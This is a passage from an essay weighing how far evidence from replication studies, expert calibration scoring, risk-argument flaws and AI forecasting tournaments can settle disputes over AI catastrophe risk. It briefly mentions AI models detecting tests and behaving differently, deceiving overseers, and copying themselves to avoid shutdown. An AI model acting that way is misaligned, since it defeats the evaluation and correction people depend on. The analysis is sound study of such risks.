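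Camerer and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, repeated 21 experiments from those two journals. They preregistered their plans, had the original authors review them, and used samples about five times the original size. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tested 274 claims from 164 papers in fields from economics to education.

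| What researchers tried to replicate | Share that replicated | Average or typical size of effects |
|---|---|---|
| 100 psychology studies | 36% | 0.20, down from 0.40 |
| 21 experiments from Nature and Science | 62% | About half the original |
| 164 social and behavioral science papers | 49% | 0.10, down from 0.25 |

These shares count a replication as successful if its result pointed the same way as the original and was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 other definitions, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest figure comes from pooling the new data with the original data, which already favored the claim. Part of the drop in effect sizes is also expected, because the replicators chose only positive results, which are more likely than others to have benefited from luck.

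A journal's prestige is a weak guide to whether its findings will hold up. The Center for Open Science reported in *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018) that eight of 21 experiments from these two leading journals failed to replicate. Peer review may still be useful, because nobody ran the same test on unreviewed work, which might have done much worse. But appearing in a good journal isn't enough to make an AI risk paper trustworthy.

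A replication can be very informative. Suppose half of a field's positive findings are true, and that a replication succeeds 90% of the time if the finding is true and 2.5% of the time if it is false. A success raises the probability that the finding is true from 50% to 97%, and a failure lowers it to 9%. These figures assume that the two studies don't share a flaw. If a badly designed test produced the original result, the same test will probably produce it again.

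### Registration, openness and forecasts

Medical trials can be compared before and after a change in the rules. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US institute. Unlike the 30 trials published before 2000, the 25 published later had all been registered in advance, with a declaration of which outcome would decide whether the treatment worked. The share reporting a significant benefit on their main outcome fell from 57% (17 of 30) to 8% (2 of 25).

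Registration could have this effect because a trial that measures many outcomes has a good chance of showing a benefit on at least one, even if the drug is useless. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of seeming to help on any one outcome, and a trial measures 20 unrelated outcomes, the chance of at least one apparent benefit is about 40%. Before registration, researchers could present that outcome as the one they had set out to study. Kaplan and Irvin found that 12 of the 25 registered trials reported a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to choose their primary outcome afterwards, they could have reported success in 12 to 14 of the 25 trials. That is 48% to 56%, close to the old rate.

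This is good evidence that registration matters, but other things also changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin rule out some alternative explanations. For example, about the same share of trials compared the treatment with a placebo in both periods. They can't rule out that ordinary heart care had improved so much that new treatments had less to add, and they say their design does not allow causal conclusions. The trials reported fewer successes after 2000, but because no one had an independent list of which drugs worked, it is only a plausible inference that their reports were also more accurate.

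A more direct test of good practices ended in a retraction. In *High replicability of newly-discovered social-behavioral findings is achievable*, Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues (2023) described how four laboratories made 16 new findings and then replicated them. UC Santa Barbara, home to one of the laboratories, announced that preregistration, large samples and faithful replication had produced high replicability, and quoted a description of the work as "an existence proof". Nature Human Behaviour retracted the paper in September 2024. A critique by Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer had led to an investigation of more than seven months, according to Jessica Hullman (2024) in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*. According to the retraction notice, quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), the team had not preregistered the measures and analyses behind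 the claim in the title, although the paper stated that it had. The team had also chosen some of them after seeing the data.

The retraction does not settle whether these practices work, but it does show that readers can't rely much on the word "preregistered" until someone compares the plan with the paper's headline claim. An outsider reading a preregistered AI safety experiment should make that comparison or find out whether a critic has.

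Tyner's replications were part of SCORE, a program in which 865 researchers tested social and behavioral science in several ways, including repeating the original analysis on the original data. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that this gave at least roughly the same result for 91% of papers that shared both data and code, and for 38% where the checkers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Gay, Miske and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Reproducibility of the Social and Behavioural Sciences*, also found higher reproducibility in journals that require data sharing. Openness therefore makes a paper much easier to check. But a false finding can still pass this check, because rerunning the same code on the same data gives the same wrong answer.

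Evidence from *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that outsiders mostly cannot use such features to pick out the papers that will hold up. The study compared measures of repeatability with other possible signs of credibility. The typical correlation was only 0.08, though the strongest reached 0.55. If half of all papers had some feature and half of all papers replicated, a correlation of 0.08 would mean that 54% of the papers with the feature replicated, compared with 46% of those without it.

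This is the most damaging result for grading AI risk research with a checklist, but it is less damaging for judging whole communities. A rule that every heart trial must register can improve cardiology without helping anyone choose between two registered trials. Evidence about whole communities is much scarcer, and Kaplan and Irvin's 55 trials are a large part of it.

People who read the papers do better than the checklists. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if a study replicates, and the price serves as the probability that it will. Markets on Camerer's 21 experiments were very accurate. For SCORE, *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) checked forecasts against 37 replications. Markets classified 73% of them correctly, and structured group discussions classified 68% correctly.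 *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) found that markets had some success but running the replication was much more informative.

Automated methods have done worse. The methods tested in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) could not distinguish claims that replicated from claims that didn't. In a public contest on 41 claims, 8 of 15 teams got a better Brier score than they would have by always answering 50%, according to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*. Informed readers seem to notice weaknesses that are hard to quantify, which is a point in favor of open criticism. AI safety researchers could run similar markets on their own experiments if someone then repeated enough of the experiments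 to settle the bets.

### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Since the 1980s the mathematician Roger Cooke has developed a way to test experts when nobody can yet check their predictions. Analysts have used it for volcanic eruptions, melting ice sheets and nuclear safety. Before estimating the unknown quantities, the experts answer questions from their field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives three numbers: a low figure that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle figure, and a high figure that it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

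An expert's three figures mark off four ranges, and for a well-calibrated expert the truth should fall in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out how the method measures departures from this. With N questions, the statistic is

2N × Σ s × ln(s/p)

where p is the expected share for each of the four ranges, s is the share that actually fell there, and Σ means adding up over the four ranges. The expert's accuracy score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a statistic at least this large.

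With 20 questions, the ideal counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1. An overconfident expert, whose ranges are too narrow, might get counts of 4, 6, 6 and 4. The statistic is then 12.4 and the score is 0.006, so the result is very unlikely to be bad luck. Counts of 3, 7, 7 and 3 give a score of 0.10 and could be bad luck. The method also rewards narrow ranges, because it weights each expert by accuracy multiplied by informativeness.

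Most experts do badly. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) covers 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 such questions. About three-quarters of the experts scored below 0.05, even though the organizers had vetted them and the questions were about their own subjects.

The differences between experts were also persistent. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel, 1,000 times per study. The real panel's average accuracy beat 95% of the shuffled panels in 20 of the 49 studies, whereas luck alone would have produced two or three such results. Weighting experts by their scores also beat equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies when the analysts tested the weights on questions they had held back. The advantage came from narrower ranges, since the weighted panels were slightly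 less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones.

In *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025), which covers 40 panels with 698 experts, agreement among the experts did not predict how well a panel would do. Experts whose ranges caught or missed the truth together with their colleagues' tended to be the more accurate members of panels that were accurate overall, but the less accurate members of inaccurate panels. An outsider therefore can't use consensus to judge whether a group is reliable, because consensus is a good sign only if the group is reliable already.

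Cooke's data also give a rough estimate of the correlation between experts' errors, which nobody can measure for AI catastrophe. Cooke compared where the truth fell within each expert's range and found an average correlation between experts of 0.39. By the formula for the effective number of judges, a panel of 17 experts, about the average size in these data, would then be equivalent to only 2.3 independent experts. AI researchers' errors might be more or less correlated than volcanologists' errors, but 0.39 is a better starting point than zero.

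Someone scoring AI experts this way could ask them about next year's benchmark results, company revenues or computing capacity. But Cooke's score treats the questions as independent, and Calleo points out that questions often share a cause. This problem would be acute for AI. If AI progress speeds up unexpectedly, a well-calibrated expert may be wrong about all of those quantities in the same direction, and look incompetent because of one surprise. In Calleo's simulations, the usual score rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Earlier critics also objected that the weights depend on which test questions the analyst picks.

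Even where the method works, analysts rarely find out whether the experts were right about the quantities they were hired to estimate, as *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* acknowledges. Researchers therefore test the method by holding back some of the questions with known answers. Those questions closely resemble the unknown quantities when an ice sheet expert is asked about ice sheets, but questions about next year's AI benchmarks are much less similar to questions about human extinction.

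### When the argument itself may be wrong

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in New York State, physicists assessed whether it might cause extinction by creating a particle of "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of the same. One influential analysis put the chance below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that nobody should take such a figure at face value. It is the probability of catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. Then

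P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report calculates the risk of catastrophe as one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds a risk of one in a million. The total risk is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

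Assuming that one paper in a thousand is flawed is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The RHIC analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the analysis would have about a 0.3% chance of containing at least one.

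Critics found flaws in the RHIC assessments. A second team put the risk below one in 5,000 on one set of assumptions and called this "a comfortable margin of error". *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that the team revised the figure to one in 50,000 after the physicist Adrian Kent criticized the analysis. The collider had already run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed another gap. The assessments relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had never destroyed the Earth, but nobody would be here to observe it if they had. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected bound was less than one in a trillion per year. Both corrections gave a lower figure than the original, so a flaw in a safety argument means that people had less reason for confidence than they thought, but is not itself evidence of danger.

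Errors can also be dangerous. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, leading American scientists who knew the stakes were high expected a nuclear device to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15. They understood the basic physics, but their model ignored the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

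An unknown flaw could raise a risk estimate of one in a billion far more than lower it, because the estimate is already close to zero. The objection to the formula that a flaw could as easily lower the risk applies only to middling estimates. Another objection is that no assessment could reassure anyone, since every argument might be flawed. Ord and colleagues reply that independent arguments help. If two safety arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, both fail only one time in a million. But if they also share an assumption that has a one in 10,000 chance of being false, both fail about one time in 10,000, and most of the benefit of the second argument is lost.

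The weakest part of the calculation is P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. No one has data on it, and the final answer is proportional to it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) avoids estimating it by treating the chance of a flawed assessment as a ceiling on the risk, perhaps one in 100 for the later Large Hadron Collider. A ceiling that high has little practical use, because most things with a flawed safety argument are presumably safe anyway. The formula can show that a tiny risk estimate is unjustified without providing the correct estimate.

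### What carries over to AI risk

Few people in the AI dispute offer figures like one in a billion, so the formula mainly affects those who are nearly certain. Suppose every argument about AI catastrophe has a 20% chance of being seriously flawed, which seems modest when so many rest on unstated premises, and that the risk is 10% if the argument is flawed. Yampolskiy's 99% then becomes 81%, LeCun's zero becomes 2%, and an estimate of 10% stays the same. An outsider can apply this correction without deciding who is right, though the result depends on the two figures they assume.

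The lessons about replication and registration apply best to experiments on current AI systems. A safety team that runs 20 tests on a model and reports only the most alarming result has the same problem as a heart trial whose researchers choose the main outcome after seeing the data. A company that reports only the most reassuring result has it too. Declaring the main test in advance would help in both cases. Independent replication would also show whether a model deceives its overseers under varied instructions or only under one particular set.

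Two differences weaken the comparison with AI safety. Some AI models can detect that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result, which isn't a problem with heart drugs. AI also changes faster than the subjects of these other fields. SCORE began in 2019 and published its main results in 2026, on papers from 2009 to 2018. At that pace, AI safety researchers would be checking claims about models that were no longer in use.

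The largest claims about AI risk are not experimental findings. They resemble Lord Kelvin's nineteenth-century estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, which he calculated from the planet's temperature and the known physics of heat. The estimate was far too low because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which generates heat inside the Earth. Replication would not have found that mistake, since anyone who repeated the calculation would have got a similar answer. Kent's recommendation for catastrophic risks seems more useful here. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent observes that scientists normally ignore an idea with a 1% chance of being right, which is sensible in everyday research but reckless when the idea is that the planet might be destroyed. Kent therefore favors having one team argue for safety and another look for flaws. For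 AI, the pessimists' case needs a team looking for flaws as much as the optimists' case does.

A few famous cases are poor evidence of how reliable experts are, because people remember the striking ones. Pessimists can cite Castle Bravo, and optimists can cite predictions of disaster that didn't come true. Suppose experts made 1,000 assessments of new technologies and got 10 badly wrong. If people remember all 10 failures and 1% of the successes, about half of the famous cases are failures, even though the experts were right 99% of the time. Famous cases can also make experts look too reliable, since a mistake that killed everyone would leave nobody to remember it.

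A fairer test would start with a complete set of assessments, such as every safety report that one agency commissioned over 30 years, and count the serious errors. Ord and colleagues found no reliable statistics even on arithmetic mistakes in risk assessments, so they had to estimate the rate partly from how often hospital staff give patients the wrong dose.

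## Forecasting tournaments and structured debates about AI risk

In a forecasting tournament, everyone answers the same questions in advance, and the organizers later score all the answers, including those that people would otherwise forget. They can't score forecasts about 2100 yet, but they can score the same people's predictions for the next few years and see whether the accurate forecasters tend to take one side on AI risk. They can also have people who disagree argue for weeks and record who changes their mind. Either result might partly replace the missing track record.

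Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Two of the three later ran the largest such tournament.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with others from their own group, then worked in mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning. The organizers rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

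Nobody can yet reward forecasts about 2100 for their accuracy, so the organizers also had participants predict each other's long-range forecasts. Someone who does this well understands what the others think, which is a different skill from predicting what will happen.

The two groups were especially far apart on AI. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. The organizers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views.

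Karger and colleagues find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as ideal Bayesians would. It is less puzzling if they were looking for support for what they already believed, with little risk of ever receiving an embarrassing score. The people most worried about AI gave extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, which supports the second explanation. They also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts were.

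The first pattern is weak evidence, because someone who expects danger only from systems far more capable than today's should give ordinary forecasts for the next few years. Near-term results couldn't discredit the skeptics' forecasts for 2100 either. The second pattern is harder to dismiss, because the organizers could check other people's forecasts, and the worried participants had misjudged them in the direction of their own views.

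### Scoring the first 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four tests of AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
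| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. On average, the superforecasters had given these outcomes a 9.7% chance and the experts 24.6%.

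The experts' lead is smaller than it looks because all four outcomes probably have the same cause, which is that language models improved faster than people expected. This is Calleo's problem of test questions that share a cause. If the outcomes were independent, one could multiply the ratios between the two columns, and the results would favor the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1, whereas a single row favors it by only 2 or 4 to 1.

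On climate technology, the experts were further off than the superforecasters. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.60 million from the experts and 0.32 million from the superforecasters. Perhaps the experts expected more from new technology in both fields, and their AI forecasts were closer by luck.

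Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, similar to the gap between an average performer and someone in the bottom 3%.

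The public is easy to beat, though. Individual forecasters failed to beat two trivial rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. Such rules would also score very well on questions about extinction until the year an extinction happened.

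The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's, which would put it ahead of roughly five people in six. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and none that it beat trend extrapolation. This supports using a group's median rather than one person's forecast on short-run questions. Whether the median is also better on questions about extinction depends on how independent people's errors are on those questions.

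#### Accuracy and views about the long run

The institute then checked whether the accurate forecasters leaned toward one view of the long-run risks, and found that they didn't. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

An outsider could use short-run forecasting records to choose between the two communities only if two conditions held. People who forecast better over three years would also have to forecast better over eighty, and the good forecasters would have to tend to agree about the risk. Nobody can check the first condition yet, and the second did not hold in the tournament. So even someone convinced that forecasting skill lasts to the end of the century can't use those records to choose between risk estimates of 0.38% and 3%.

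A small correlation could still have gone undetected. With 169 people, a correlation must be about 0.15 to be statistically significant, and 38 questions measure skill imprecisely. If luck accounted for three-quarters of the variation in people's scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would show up as only 0.15.

Which group an outsider favors also depends on which questions they count. This is the generality problem again. The AI questions alone favor the experts, who were less wrong and also more worried, while all 38 questions together favor neither group. The record on AI questions seems more relevant to AI risk, but it contains little more than the one surprise.

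### Eight weeks of organized argument

The writer Scott Alexander suggested that the tournament failed to change minds because many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and a couple of months was too little time to discuss them alongside a dozen other questions.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (*Risk Analysis*, 2025), describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 people skeptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, and the concerned participants were all domain experts. The median skeptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

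Every participant estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse counted as unrecoverable if the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

| Median estimate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

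The gap shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because concerned participants lowered their estimates. Little of the change came from argument. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed this to the attention AI risk had started getting from policymakers and the public after GPT-4 was released, shortly before the study.

Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they disagreed either. They also agreed about much of the future. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The skeptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause some severe outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction or a collapse in population or well-being,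 and the concerned group gave 40%.

The concerned and skeptical groups disagreed mostly about timing. The concerned group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. They also differed on how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Many skeptics didn't consider themselves relaxed about AI, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

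#### Questions that might settle it

Participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their view of the larger dispute. The best ones would have answers by 2030 that brought the two sides closer together.

Take a question that both sides thought important: will evaluators find by 2030 that an AI system can copy itself and avoid being shut down? Suppose, with invented figures, that a concerned participant puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of this finding at 60%. The finding would raise their estimate to 29%, and its absence would lower it to 19%. A skeptic puts the risk at 1% and the chance of the finding at 20%, and would move to 3% or 0.5%. They are 24 points apart now. They would be 26 points apart after a "yes" and 18.5 after a "no". An onlooker who thinks the finding 40% likely should expect a gap of

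0.4 × 26 + 0.6 × 18.5 = 21.5

which is about a tenth smaller than today's.

The gap shrinks in this example only because the two people disagree about what evaluators will find. If they agreed on that, the expected gap couldn't shrink, since each person's present estimate is the average of what they would believe after either answer. A "yes" also pushes them further apart in percentage points, even though it triples the skeptic's estimate.

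The best real crux, which was very similar to this one, was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find such capabilities by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. They had hoped for a larger reduction, but they point out that if one question could resolve most of the disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

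The two sides mostly wanted to know different things. The concerned group's best questions were about alignment research, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Progress in many AI capabilities and the near-term economic effects of AI are widely discussed, but they were weak cruxes for both groups, so even an excellent track record on those subjects is of limited use in resolving this dispute.

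The two groups also disagreed about which kind of reasoning to trust. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they doubted that theoretical arguments with many steps were much use for forecasting. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight, and started from what happened to large mammals on most continents when a more intelligent species arrived. In reliabilist terms, these are different processes for forming beliefs, and one could compare them on past questions where people used both. The Forecasting Research Institute proposes studying whether trust in theoretical arguments correlates with accuracy.

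#### Waiting for one's peers

One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030.

Rosenberg and colleagues offer two explanations. People may conform to those around them or, more likely in their view, may reason that if colleagues they trust have changed their minds, surprising new evidence must have appeared. The second is sensible for one person, because a skeptic can't read every safety paper and a respected fellow skeptic who becomes alarmed has probably seen new evidence.

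Deferring to one's peers works less well when everybody does it. If ten skeptics each wait for the other nine, new evidence may change none of their minds. If two change their minds for a bad reason, the rest may follow, and the errors of all ten are then no longer independent. An outsider in 2030 who sees one camp change its mind will need to find out how many of its members looked at the new evidence themselves.

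The choice of participants makes peer influence more of a concern. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds AI safety research, paid for the study, and its staff and others in the effective altruism community referred the concerned participants. Choosing people who disagree strongly is reasonable in a study of why people disagree, but it means the medians of 20% and 0.12% don't show what AI experts or forecasters in general believe. Participants referred by the same network may also have similar reasons for concern, and worried researchers from elsewhere might have named different cruxes. It isn't obvious which result the funder would have preferred.

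Scholars who collaborate with their opponents normally converge little. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed such scholars and found that about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of them at least learned when each side's idea holds, because they ran studies together. The participants in the AI risk discussions couldn't test claims about 2100 by experiment, so it is less surprising that their views barely changed.

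#### One evening at Harvard

Newcomers' views are much easier to change. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He gave a 13-minute talk, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes, and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

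The question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%. That overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by just one range. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times.

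| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The groups had started with similar estimates, so the differences between them arose during the event. Newcomers also gained the most confidence. The 20% figure for experts represents only two people, too few to show a trend, but the arguments fairly clearly had less effect on people who already knew them.

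Many beginners thus changed their estimates after an hour, while the skeptics in the adversarial collaboration hardly changed theirs in eight weeks. The beginners' shift should not be treated as evidence about AI. They had heard one speaker, with objections, and a good talk by a skeptic might have lowered their estimates just as easily. The study did not include such a talk for comparison. The audience had also chosen to attend, one of the two researchers was the speaker, and people who answer a survey right after a talk may feel some pressure to agree with it. The study does show how quickly a person's probability estimate can come to reflect whom they happened to hear first.

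### Forecasts since the tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public new questions every month. In the second round, reported in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered, including computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy think tank staff. The institute revised its first report on the panel, *Introducing LEAP*, after outside critics found an error in it.

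A panel has an advantage over a single tournament because the same people answer again after the world has changed. In the summer of 2025, members of one panel predicted how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. They answered again nine months later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups fell by about half without any organized debate. The superforecasters, who had expected less from AI, moved further, as one would hope if people were learning from events.

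Experts have still underestimated the pace of AI progress. Late in 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that would take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR reported a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before that survey had closed.

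Mathematics was the biggest surprise. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are some of the most famous problems in mathematics, and OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them in September 2026. The 60% forecast does reasonably well on that result, with a Brier score of 0.16, because it covered the whole period to 2040 and didn't specify when the event would happen. Panel member Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, admits giving a 7% chance by the end of 2027, which scores a much worse 0.86.

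Todd compares several groups' forecasts over 18 months and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd's assessment of company leaders is generous, because he suggests that what they predicted for six months' time tended to happen in six to 18 months, and most people's forecasts would seem accurate if they were allowed three times as long. Forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic growth yet.

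#### The record of people who worry about AI

Most people in these studies weren't selected for their views on AI risk. A survey by the organization AI Digest comes closer to a track record for the AI safety field. Its 421 respondents were mostly early in their careers, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction. The research group Epoch AI compared their forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened:

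| Quantity | When asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
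| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These are good forecasts of benchmarks, and people can evidently worry about AI without exaggerating its progress. But we can't conclude that the respondents forecast better than the tournament's superforecasters, because the superforecasters were predicting three years ahead rather than one. Some respondents also knew about o3, a new OpenAI model that had just raised several of these scores sharply.

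They did worse on effects outside the laboratory. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating from "medium" to "high" for its models' ability to help people create biological and similar weapons, and it did. They also expected about three times as much public concern as there was. Public concern is more relevant to the dispute than any benchmark, because the two sides in the adversarial collaboration disagreed about how well society would respond to danger.

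Epoch AI also compared respondents who expected AI to be able to do every job by 2030 with those who expected it later. The second group did very slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Unlike the tournament, this test used only questions about AI, yet short-run accuracy again didn't show which long-run view to trust.

### From the speed of AI to the size of the risk

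In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panel members for the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. They answered first assuming slow AI progress up to 2030, with AI remaining a capable assistant, and then assuming rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table gives the medians from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, and the experts' overall estimates and AI models' forecasts from its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

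| Catastrophe by | Experts, slow progress | Experts, overall | Experts, rapid progress | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% | 0.47% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 6% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 12.3% |

By the experts' figures, the risk this century is five times as high if AI progress is rapid as it is if progress is slow. Experts have repeatedly underestimated the speed of AI progress, and anyone who did so will have given too little weight to the rapid scenario. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 20% likely and slow progress 80%. Their estimate of the risk by 2100 should be 3.6%. If they decide that rapid progress is 60% likely, it should rise to 6.8%, even though they think each scenario is as dangerous as before.

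This seems to be the best use of short-run accuracy so far, but it can't settle the main dispute. Beating a benchmark forecast is far from matching the best humans at everything by 2030. The correction also depends on the experts' conditional estimates, the 2% and the 10%, which are as untested as any other number about 2100. It would not change the estimate of a skeptic who thinks the risk is 0.1% however fast AI advances.

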